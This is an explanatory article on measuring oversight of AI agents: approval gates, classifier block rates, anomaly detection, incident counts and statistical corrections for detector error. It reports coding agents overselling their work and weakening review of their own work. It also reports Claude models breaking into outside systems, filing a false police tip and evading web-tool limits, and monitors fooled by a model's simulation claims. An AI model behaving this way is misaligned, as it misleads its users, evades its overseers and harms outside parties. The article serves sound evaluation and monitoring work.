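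People may also approve quickly because they supervise the agent in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review approval requests less closely. The approval prompt may also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could have approved it.

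Sending more actions to human reviewers doesn't necessarily improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second gate's routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones, although that gate looks safer.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August post reports an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

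The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only the testers or only the classifier, and subtraction gives the numbers stopped by both and by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
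| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers in this study weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval and may have been less careful than usual, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The substituted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the request to clean up old branches. This difference may help explain why the classifier missed 11% in this study and 17% of the real cases in March. If the commands had nothing to do with the testers' tasks, they may also have been especially easy to catch for a classifier that compares actions with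 the user's request.

The experiment also measured only misses, because every command in the comparison was dangerous. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic separately reports a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which suggests that the classifier is far from blocking everything, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the default on several subscription plans. The post also promotes a 25% increase in pull requests among business users of auto mode and reports fewer harmful sessions with auto mode than with manual approval. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the testers probably were inattentive. But the 13.6% may not apply to developers protecting systems they are responsible for, and Anthropic still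 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The share of sessions with a block

Some companies report the number of sessions that contained a block instead of the number of blocked actions. A team at the software company Gusto found that roughly 10% of its Claude Code session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

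The figure is compatible with that claim, but it could also arise if the agent never exceeded its authority and every denial was a mistake. If the classifier's false positive rate is 0.4%, a session contains 25 reviewed actions and the mistakes are independent, 9.5% of sessions will contain at least one wrong denial, as in the earlier example of errors per tool call. Gusto's sessions may contain more or fewer reviewed actions, and only a check of the denials themselves could show whether they were correct. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the classifier had been right when it stopped him, which is encouraging but covers only his own sessions.

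The same engineer switches to manual review when he works on live infrastructure. If other staff do the same, auto mode can't deny any actions in the riskiest sessions, however often the agent oversteps. The 10% figure would also depend on whether its denominator includes these sessions.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, publishes figures for its own gate, also called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the gate's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Cursor's 7% and Gusto's 10% count different events. When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, the agent often finds another approach without involving the user, so a chat can contain several blocks and no interruption.

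Gomes and McPeak add that some large customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked within their organisations. The 40% and 4% figures are not directly comparable, because the 4% covers all users of the new gate and only the small share of actions that reach its classifier. They also don't give a rate of correct blocks for either period, so the figures show less friction but can't establish whether safety improved.

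### When one action gets several verdicts

A classifier built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same case, so Cursor ran cases repeatedly to test for this. According to Gomes and McPeak, when the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the instructions were usually too vague, and the developers tightened them. The developers also had to relabel or rebuild their test cases whenever they changed the categories of behaviour that the classifier should recognise, because the old labels no longer matched the policy.

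Unstable verdicts add random variation to live counts. If 100 actions a month each have a 40% chance of being blocked, and the verdicts are independent, the gate will typically block about 40 but could easily block 32 or 48. The count can change that much even if the agent, the work and the policy stay the same. To find out how many verdicts are unstable, the operator would have to run a sample of cases through the gate more than once.

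A user's override can create a second verdict on the same action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, which the reviewer then judges again, taking the user's approval into account. If the reviewer allows the retry, the log contains one denial and one approval. Counting verdicts gives a 50% block rate, while counting final outcomes gives no blocks. Reporting both counts is more informative, because the override may mean that the first verdict was a false positive or that the user approved something unwise.

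One verdict can also cover several actions. When Claude Code's classifier denies a connection to a website during an interactive session, the software reuses that denial for the rest of the turn, so ten attempts to connect to that site would involve only one decision by the classifier.

Claude Code sometimes blocks an action without a verdict from its classifier. It does this as a precaution when the classifier's response is unreadable or when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request. It leaves these denials off its list of recently denied actions, so a count from that list would be lower than the number of actions the software stopped. They belong in a separate category from the classifier's blocks, because combining the two would make a technical fault look like a judgement about the agent.

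Operators can avoid some of these problems by recording who or what made each decision. Anthropic's log event for permission decisions records the verdict and its source, such as a setting or the user. It also distinguishes one-time approvals from permanent ones, so an operator can exclude actions that ran under a standing rule from the approval rate for human reviewers. OpenAI's *running codex safely* lists approval decisions and network denials as separate kinds of event. An approved command might still fail to reach a website because the network control blocks the connection, so the operator has to state whether it counts decisions at the approval step or at the network control.

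## Counting anomalies: from automatic flag to confirmed incident

In the example log, the gate allowed 10 out-of-scope actions without anyone noticing at the time. Operators also monitor the agent's wider behaviour to find such cases, and some publish the number of anomalies they detect. "Anomaly" can mean three things.

- A statistical departure is a number well outside its usual range, such as 75 handovers to staff on a day when the agent would normally make 50.
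- A rule match is behaviour that fits a pattern someone wrote down in advance, such as two refunds on one order.
- A judgement is a reader's conclusion that the agent behaved wrongly, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. The reader may be a person or a model.

The same behaviour can be an anomaly in one sense and not in another. All 75 handovers may be correct if the shop is holding a sale. An agent that has misquoted the same policy since launch is wrong, but its daily numbers may never change. The units also differ, because a statistical departure often describes a whole day, whereas a rule match or a judgement usually concerns one conversation. A total of all three is therefore very hard to interpret.

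### Setting a baseline and a threshold

To detect statistical departures, an operator needs a metric, a baseline window and a threshold. Suppose the metric is the number of conversations that the refund agent hands to staff each day. The example log has 1,500 handovers in a 30-day month, or 50 a day. The operator uses the previous four weeks as its baseline window, and the daily numbers in that window have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 7. The distance of a new day's number x from the baseline is

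z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A day with 68 handovers has a z-score of (68 − 50) / 7, or about 2.6. It counts as an anomaly if the operator's threshold is 2, but not if it is 3.

| Threshold | Flags days with more than | False alarms | Chance of a flag each day if a fault raises the average to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2 | 64 handovers | About 8 a year | 50% |
| z = 3 | 71 handovers | About 1 every two years | 16% |

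These figures assume that the daily numbers follow a bell curve. The stricter threshold removes nearly all the false alarms, so the operator can report far fewer anomalies even though the agent hasn't changed. But it would take about six days on average to detect the fault, compared with two for the looser threshold.

The number of flags also grows with the number of metrics. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on AWS, recommends two to four weeks of baseline data on measures such as tool choice, handovers and completed tasks. If an operator tracked 20 unrelated metrics with a threshold of 2, chance alone would produce at least one flag on about 37% of days.

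Some thresholds fix the number of flags in advance. If an operator flags the 5% of conversations with the most tool calls each month, it will always flag 450 out of 9,000, however well or badly the agent behaves.

### How a rolling baseline absorbs slow change

An agent's normal behaviour changes as its operator updates it and as customers ask different questions. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling baseline, which drops old data as new data arrives, with weekly windows for agents that are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

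A rolling baseline can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the refund agent's daily handovers rise by one each week. After 26 weeks it hands over 76 conversations a day, or 25% of those it answers, up from 17%. But the average of the previous four weeks has also risen, to about 74, so z is about 0.3. Over those six months, the looser threshold would produce about eight flags instead of the usual four, and the operator could easily dismiss the extra ones as chance. With a baseline fixed at 50, the average day would have reached the looser threshold after 14 weeks.

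AWS gives "a slowly rising escalation rate" as an example of what anomaly detection can catch, but detection against a rolling baseline catches the rise only if the baseline moves more slowly than the rate. An operator can also keep the original baseline and check the rate against both. AWS also recommends dashboards that show behaviour over time, where someone might notice the rise without an automatic flag.

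Neither kind of baseline helps detect a fault that was already present when the operator collected the baseline data. If the shop's policy page was already out of date by then, refunds that are $10 too small look normal.

A real departure also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has got worse. AWS distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes, and performance drift, in which output quality declines. A sale that brings in more orders with several parcels causes data drift. If the shop starts refunding delivery charges, that causes concept drift, because the correct refund for the cracked kettle rises from $84 to $94. Either change could produce the same number of flags, but only the refund change calls for a new policy page.

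### From flag to severity rating

Flagging is the first of four stages. In triage, someone quickly checks each flag, discards those with an obvious harmless explanation and decides who should examine the rest. In confirmation, the chosen examiner looks more closely, perhaps checking the payment records, to establish whether anything went wrong. The last stage is to rate the severity of each confirmed case by how much harm it did or could have done.

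Suppose that rules and a model judge flag 450 of the 9,000 answered conversations in the example log.

| Stage | Conversations | Share of answered |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 5% |
| Kept after triage | 150 | 1.7% |
| Confirmed as a problem | 50 | 0.6% |
| Confirmed, with harm to a customer | 5 | 0.06% |

The operator could report either 450 anomalies or 5 incidents. Published counts tend to come from the first or last stage of this process. Gusto's figure for sessions with a denial, for example, is a count of flags, while AI companies' public disclosures usually describe confirmed incidents. The counts from the stages in between are more useful for judging the detector because they show what share of flags led to a confirmed problem, which here was one in nine.

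The later counts depend on how much work the reviewers do. If they had time to review only 75 of the 150 conversations, they would probably confirm about 25 problems, and the agent would appear twice as reliable.

The count of five harmed customers also includes only those whose conversations the monitoring flagged. The earlier audit found 90 wrong refunds in the same month, so the monitoring process missed at least 40 even if all 50 confirmed problems were wrong refunds. The auditor's reviewer blamed 25 of the 90 on the outdated policy page. If each of those left a customer $10 short, at least 20 customers lost money without appearing in the count of five, though the operator may not regard a $10 loss as harm.

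AWS recommends sorting flags into three queues to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many minor alerts that they start to ignore serious ones. Performance anomalies, such as slow replies, go to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies go to human review, and anything relevant to security goes straight to urgent escalation. Separate queues also make published counts easier to understand, because a single total of 450 could be mostly slow replies or mostly attempts to read other customers' orders. But the "confirmed" cases in each queue may have met different standards, since software closes some cases and people close others.

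AWS sells the monitoring service its guidance recommends and offers no data on how well the method works. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report by authors from universities, companies and civil society groups, is more open about the drawbacks. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and that a poorly calibrated system may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

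Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The authors argue that the need for it depends on

- the stakes of the agent's actions,
- how easily someone can reverse them, and
- what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools.

On this view, an operator should watch an agent that issues refunds more closely than one that summarises documents. The refund agent may then produce more flags per conversation, even if it makes fewer mistakes, because its operator set a lower threshold for flagging.

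Monitoring that can stop the agent also lowers the count of harmed customers, just as the gate kept the wrong refund in the kettle conversation out of the count. An operator who reports harm should therefore say whether the monitoring could intervene or only record.

### Overselling and weakened review in coding sessions

Severity filters can change a rate by more than a factor of ten, as the AI research lab Transluce found in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). The lab searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of behaviour. One was overselling, in which the agent gives the user the impression that its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. The other was weakening the review or monitoring of its own work without the user's permission. Identifying either one is a judgement about behaviour, so it doesn't require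 a baseline.

More than half of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of coding sessions collected from open-source developers' public repositories. The rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Each behaviour had a rubric with a definition, a series of steps and worked examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from the researchers' descriptions. The researchers revised them after testing them on 100 random sessions and comparing the resulting verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 5 then judged each session, recording whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call and whether the case was severe.

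To reduce false alarms, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol challenge the severe verdicts. For each one, it wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

The judge rated a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as a change that was hard to undo, or if the behaviour was blatant. In one severe case of overselling, an agent tried to ask the user 16 planning questions, but the tool was broken and returned no answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as agreed decisions. In a milder case of overselling, which the judge did not rate as severe, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it as "verified working", although it couldn't see the page.

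| Behaviour | Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling | Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakened review | SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Weakened review | Transluce | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Someone writing a headline about SWE-chat could therefore report that agents oversold their work in more than a third of sessions or in fewer than one in fifty. The higher figure is relevant to a developer deciding whether to check an agent's claims, while the lower one is more informative about serious misconduct. Transluce leads with the severe cases, which seems reasonable given how minor some of the others are.

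The severe rates probably leave out some serious cases. Under the rubric, the judge had to answer "no" unless the transcript showed clear evidence of severity, and the researchers often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol examined only cases the judge had called severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find cases the judge had missed. An operator with a hand-checked sample can correct a count for both kinds of error.

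The post also gives two different bases for its percentages. The introduction presents 1.8% and 1.9% as shares of SWE-chat sessions, which matches the chart, but the conclusion applies them to all 8,600 transcripts, including Transluce's own. The introduction must be right, because combining the two sources would give about 1.1% for each behaviour.

One user's sessions contained 41 of the severe cases of weakened review, which the researchers describe as almost half. That is consistent with a total of about 95 (1.9% of 4,990), but the chart of cases by user adds up to only 76. Without that user's 41 cases, the severe rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%.

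The researchers suggest that this user had so many cases because their sessions included explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no such rules, so the agent had no review requirement to weaken. A developer who sets strict rules could therefore record more violations than one who sets none, even if the agent behaves the same way in both projects. Dividing by only the sessions that required review would be fairer and would give a rate above 14.7%.

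Under Transluce's rule, a case still counts if the agent later repairs it. If an agent claims that everything works and corrects itself three turns later, the judge still counts the first claim as overselling. OpenTelemetry, by contrast, advises against counting technical errors that were recovered. Transluce's rule makes sense for false claims, because the user may have acted on the claim before the correction. But it also gives an agent that corrects its mistakes the same score as one that never does.

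The results may not apply to coding agents in general. The same judge found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, and the difference could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, handled 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling. The rates for individual models range from 17.4% for Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but each of those is based on fewer than 50 sessions. Transluce warns against using these rates to compare models because developers used them for different work.

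### Incidents that operators find months later

Even a count of confirmed incidents can rise long after the period it covers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic searched only the tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

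That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. In July, Anthropic would therefore have reported no break-ins for January, when the correct number was one.

In the wider search of 481 million transcripts that followed, a first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The 9.2 million flags show how widely the company searched, but they are almost no evidence of how often Claude misbehaved. The count of four incidents also depends on the unit, because one incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so counting runs instead gives seven.

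The company also reassessed the first three incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that Claude had behaved recklessly. An operator that counted only incidents caused by the model might have reported none of the three in July and all three in September.

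A detector can also miss an incident in a transcript it examines. When Anthropic tested new monitors on those three incidents, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the event caught two. They missed the most worrying case because they classified it as harmless based on Claude's claims that it was in a simulation.

The threshold for an incident matters just as much in these reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a search of recent internal tests for sandbox escapes and mistakes in how staff had set up the sandbox. The company found various setup mistakes that models had made use of, but none that compromised an outside system. Counting every setup mistake as an incident, rather than only compromises, would therefore raise the total above zero.

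On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases, this time from the company's everyday use of Claude as well as from tests. It groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- working around a restriction on access to data, and
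- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's own web tool.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict its September finding of "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which is a narrower claim than "no other cases". The company also limits its assessment of minimal real-world impact to the cases "identified to date", so there may be more. A reader can't calculate a rate from the four categories without knowing how many cases they contain and how many transcripts the company searched.

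The clearest example of late discovery is a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police say Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the company told the police in the week of its October report. Any July count that Anthropic published before late September would have omitted this case.

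The police and Anthropic also emphasise different aspects of its severity. The police department's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which supports Anthropic's view that the impact was minimal. The police reply that their safeguards don't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. A rating based on the outcome would be low and one based on the behaviour would be higher, so an operator should say which it uses. Under Transluce's rubric, either the outcome or the behaviour can make a case severe.

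The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a State Department website are similarly hard to count. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a department spokesman says that all 20 were incomplete and that officials didn't process them. One operator could count 20 unauthorised submissions, while another could count no incidents because none of the applications was processed.

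Sometimes an outsider finds a case first, so an operator's count can be incomplete even after a careful internal search. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report, says that OpenAI had earlier disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It adds that Transluce detected a failed, unsophisticated attack on the Department of Education's site by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

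Late discoveries make recent periods look better than older ones, because people have had less time to find the problems. Suppose the operator of the refund agent reports five harmed customers at the end of a month, and two more complain over the next eight weeks, raising the total to seven. At the end of the following month, the operator reports six for that month. Comparing seven with six makes the agent seem to have improved, but the first month had only five known cases at the same stage. The operator can avoid this by publishing the date of its last search with each count and comparing counts taken equally long after each month ended.

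## Correcting a count for detector mistakes and small numbers

An operator can search its old logs again, as Anthropic did, and add the cases it finds to the count. If it knows how often its detector misses real cases and how often it flags cases wrongly, it can also estimate the number of each mistake without finding them individually.

Suppose an agent sends 100,000 actions to a gate, and 100 of them (0.1%) are dangerous. The gate has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier in March 2026. It blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 (0.4%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. The log therefore shows about 483 blocked actions, nearly five times the number of dangerous actions the agent attempted.

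### Why most blocks can be wrong

Only 83 of the 483 blocks (17%) are correct. The miss rate is also 17%, but this is a coincidence. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the event is as well as how accurate the detector is.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,150 | 380 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
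| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The gate has the same error rates in every row. If the agent improves and attempts fewer dangerous actions, a larger share of the blocks will be mistakes, so the gate will seem worse.

Anthropic points out that an agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block, so users may barely notice 400 wrong blocks in 100,000 actions. Those errors matter much more to someone who treats the number of blocks as a count of dangerous actions.

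### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct such a count, which researchers have long used for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true rate of dangerous actions, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate. The gate flags a share 1 − m of the dangerous actions and a share f of the harmless ones:

flagged rate = θ × (1 − m) + (1 − θ) × f

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

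flagged rate = f + θ × (1 − m − f)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.4826%, so the true rate is θ = (0.4826% − 0.4%) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004) = 0.1%.

The result is exact only because the example uses the gate's exact error rates. If the operator believed the false positive rate was 0.3%, the same 483 blocks would give an estimate of 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. If it believed the false positive rate was 0.5%, the estimate would be −0.02%, which is impossible. The estimate is negative because a gate with a false positive rate of 0.5% would be expected to block about 500 harmless actions, more than the 483 actions blocked in total.

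Errors of this size are realistic. Anthropic's 0.4% corresponds to 40 blocks in 10,000 tool calls. If those calls are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.29% to 0.54%. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value 95% of the time.) Some of the 10,000 calls may also have been dangerous. If 10 were, about 8 of the 40 blocks were probably correct, and the false positive rate was nearer 0.3%.

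The miss rate matters much less here. Lowering it from 17% to 9% moves the estimate only to 0.09%, and raising it to 30% moves the estimate only to 0.12%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a content moderation paper, makes the same point about rare violations. Its rule of thumb is to start correcting when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the gate example, the false positive rate is more than 80% of the measured rate.

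An operator who claims that 0.1% of actions are dangerous therefore has to know the detector's false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Measuring it to within 0.02 points would take about 380,000 hand-labelled harmless actions, nearly four times as many actions as the gate handled. Reading all 483 blocked actions instead would take far less work.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation in the other direction, to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. A buyer who accepts at most 0.1% dangerous actions would compare the flagged rate with 0.483%. An error in the false positive rate affects this test just as much.

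The correction also assumes that the error rates measured in one set of cases apply to the others. According to the software site Hyrax, the testers' block rate fell during a session in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, while the classifier's stayed flat, so a single miss rate could describe the classifier but not the testers.

### Correcting a model judge

Operators can apply the same correction to a model that judges whether conversations succeeded, once someone has labelled a sample of cases by hand to measure the judge's errors. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate both error rates from such a sample and put them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their confidence interval accounts for random variation in both the hand-labelled sample and the cases labelled only by the judge.

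Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a newer method that doesn't require separate error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate for all cases and subtracts the judge's average error in the hand-labelled sample. Suppose a model judge passes 6,600 of the 9,000 answered conversations in the example log (73%), and a person labels a random 200 of them. The judge passed 146 of those 200 and the person passed 126, so the judge's pass rate was 10 percentage points too high. The corrected success rate is 63%.

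If the judge wrongly passed 24 of the 200 conversations and wrongly failed 4, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 68%. The person's 200 labels alone would give 56% to 70%, so the judge's verdicts on thousands of other conversations narrow the interval only a little.

A variant called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts, so that a poor judge affects the estimate less. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction in a study of scientific peer review, where a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers software that applies PPI to small samples.

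| Work | Hand-labelled cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | About 200 | A 95% interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones |
| Chen and colleagues | 41 to 49 | 90% intervals 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 164 | A corrected rate for 65,704 pairs |
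| Arawjo | 25 in an example, and never fewer than 15 | Corrected comparisons of three models on 80 items each |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals that Chen and colleagues report are wide because the judges were weak. The formula divides by 1 − m − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the weakest judges in the study it was 0.14, which multiplies any sampling error about sevenfold. Even the PPI++ intervals are not impressive, since a plain 90% interval using only the 41 to 49 human labels would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing useful.

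Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different judges. They tested seven on the same kind of chatbot votes, and none gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on cases with and without the event being counted must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the human labels. If the event occurs in 0.1% of cases, the judge must be right about 99.9% of the time.

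The two methods also differ when the agent changes after a person has labelled the sample. In the example above, the judge made most of its mistakes on unsolved conversations. If the agent starts to solve more problems, those conversations become rarer and the 10-point deduction becomes too large, so PPI underestimates the success rate. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen avoids this bias as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

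The judge's error rates, m and f, can change with the model it is assessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The quantity 1 − m − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A correction that reused one model's error rates for the other made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. An operator that replaces its agent's model should therefore label a fresh sample.

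High agreement between a judge and human reviewers doesn't remove the need for a correction, because a few points of error can matter a great deal if they all favour the same side. Arawjo describes a judge that reached "substantial agreement" with people and still produced a difference that looked highly significant but was entirely false.

### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate for Anthropic's classifier corresponds to nine misses among 52 real out-of-scope actions. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate.

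Anthropic probably averaged the first stage's 6.6% miss rate over several runs. Repeated runs measure how much the classifier's verdicts vary, but they don't test it on new kinds of dangerous action. Five runs on 52 cases produce 260 verdicts about the same 52 cases.

Anthropic's later test on 1,053 dangerous commands gives a narrower 95% range for the classifier's miss rate, about 9% to 13% if the commands were independent. But those commands were probably easier to judge than the 52 real actions. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a large set of easier cases can produce a narrow range that excludes the miss rate on real actions.

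### A month without an incident

Suppose the refund agent handles 9,000 conversations in a month without an incident. That month's incident rate is zero, but the underlying chance of an incident is probably higher. If that chance is p in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the probability of a month with no incidents is (1 − p)^9,000.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For n conversations,

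(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With 9,000 conversations, the bound is one incident in 3,000 conversations, or three a month. An operator whose agent averages three incidents a month would still see none in about 5% of months.

The rule assumes the operator notices every incident. If the operator's detector misses 17% of them, the month is only as much evidence as 7,470 fully checked conversations, and the bound rises to about 3.6 incidents a month. The real miss rate could be much higher if customers leave without complaining.

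Repeated or similar conversations weaken the evidence further. Suppose the 9,000 conversations came in 900 groups of 10 nearly identical requests, and the agent treats every request in a group the same way. The operator then has only 900 independent trials, and the bound rises to one incident in 300 conversations, or 30 a month. Pairs from one paper are also related, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs.

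A month without incidents also reveals little about unusual requests. If 5% of the conversations concerned orders with several parcels, the operator saw only 450 of them, so the upper bound on their incident rate is one in 150.

### How much use it takes to show that a harm is rare

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It examines how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

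| What the test drives should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row uses the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, but only two months to reach the injury target. The second row requires many more miles because an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths, from (1.96 / 0.2)², where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

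The choice of event changes these distances. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets 291 million miles for the first target. Fatal crashes suit the formula better, because several people can die in one crash and those deaths aren't independent.

By the same arithmetic, the refund agent's operator would need 300,000 conversations without a serious incident, or 33 months at 9,000 a month, to show that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 20% would take about 89 years. The operator would replace the model many times before then, and conversations handled by an old model are weak evidence about a new one.

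Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, and suggest adding methods such as simulation and carefully designed pilot studies. They find that injuries and ordinary crashes can be measured over far shorter distances. An operator can likewise learn more from frequent events, such as wrong refunds, than from waiting for a rare disaster, but it then has to argue that the frequent events are related to the rare one.

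### An audit of flagged and unflagged cases

An operator doesn't have to rely on published error rates. It can audit its own gate or judge:

1. Write down what counts as an event, and choose the period, before drawing the sample.
2. Sample at random from the flagged cases and, separately, from the unflagged ones. If there are few flagged cases, label them all.
3. Mix the two groups and hide the detector's verdict from the people who label them. Each trace should stop at the action in question, because the agent's next message may reveal that the gate blocked it.
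4. Have a second person label some of the cases independently, to see how much the result depends on the labeller.
5. Scale the results up to the full log and publish them with an interval.

Auditors who find a problem in one area shouldn't then search harder there unless their method allows for it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered inference (PPI) methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next.

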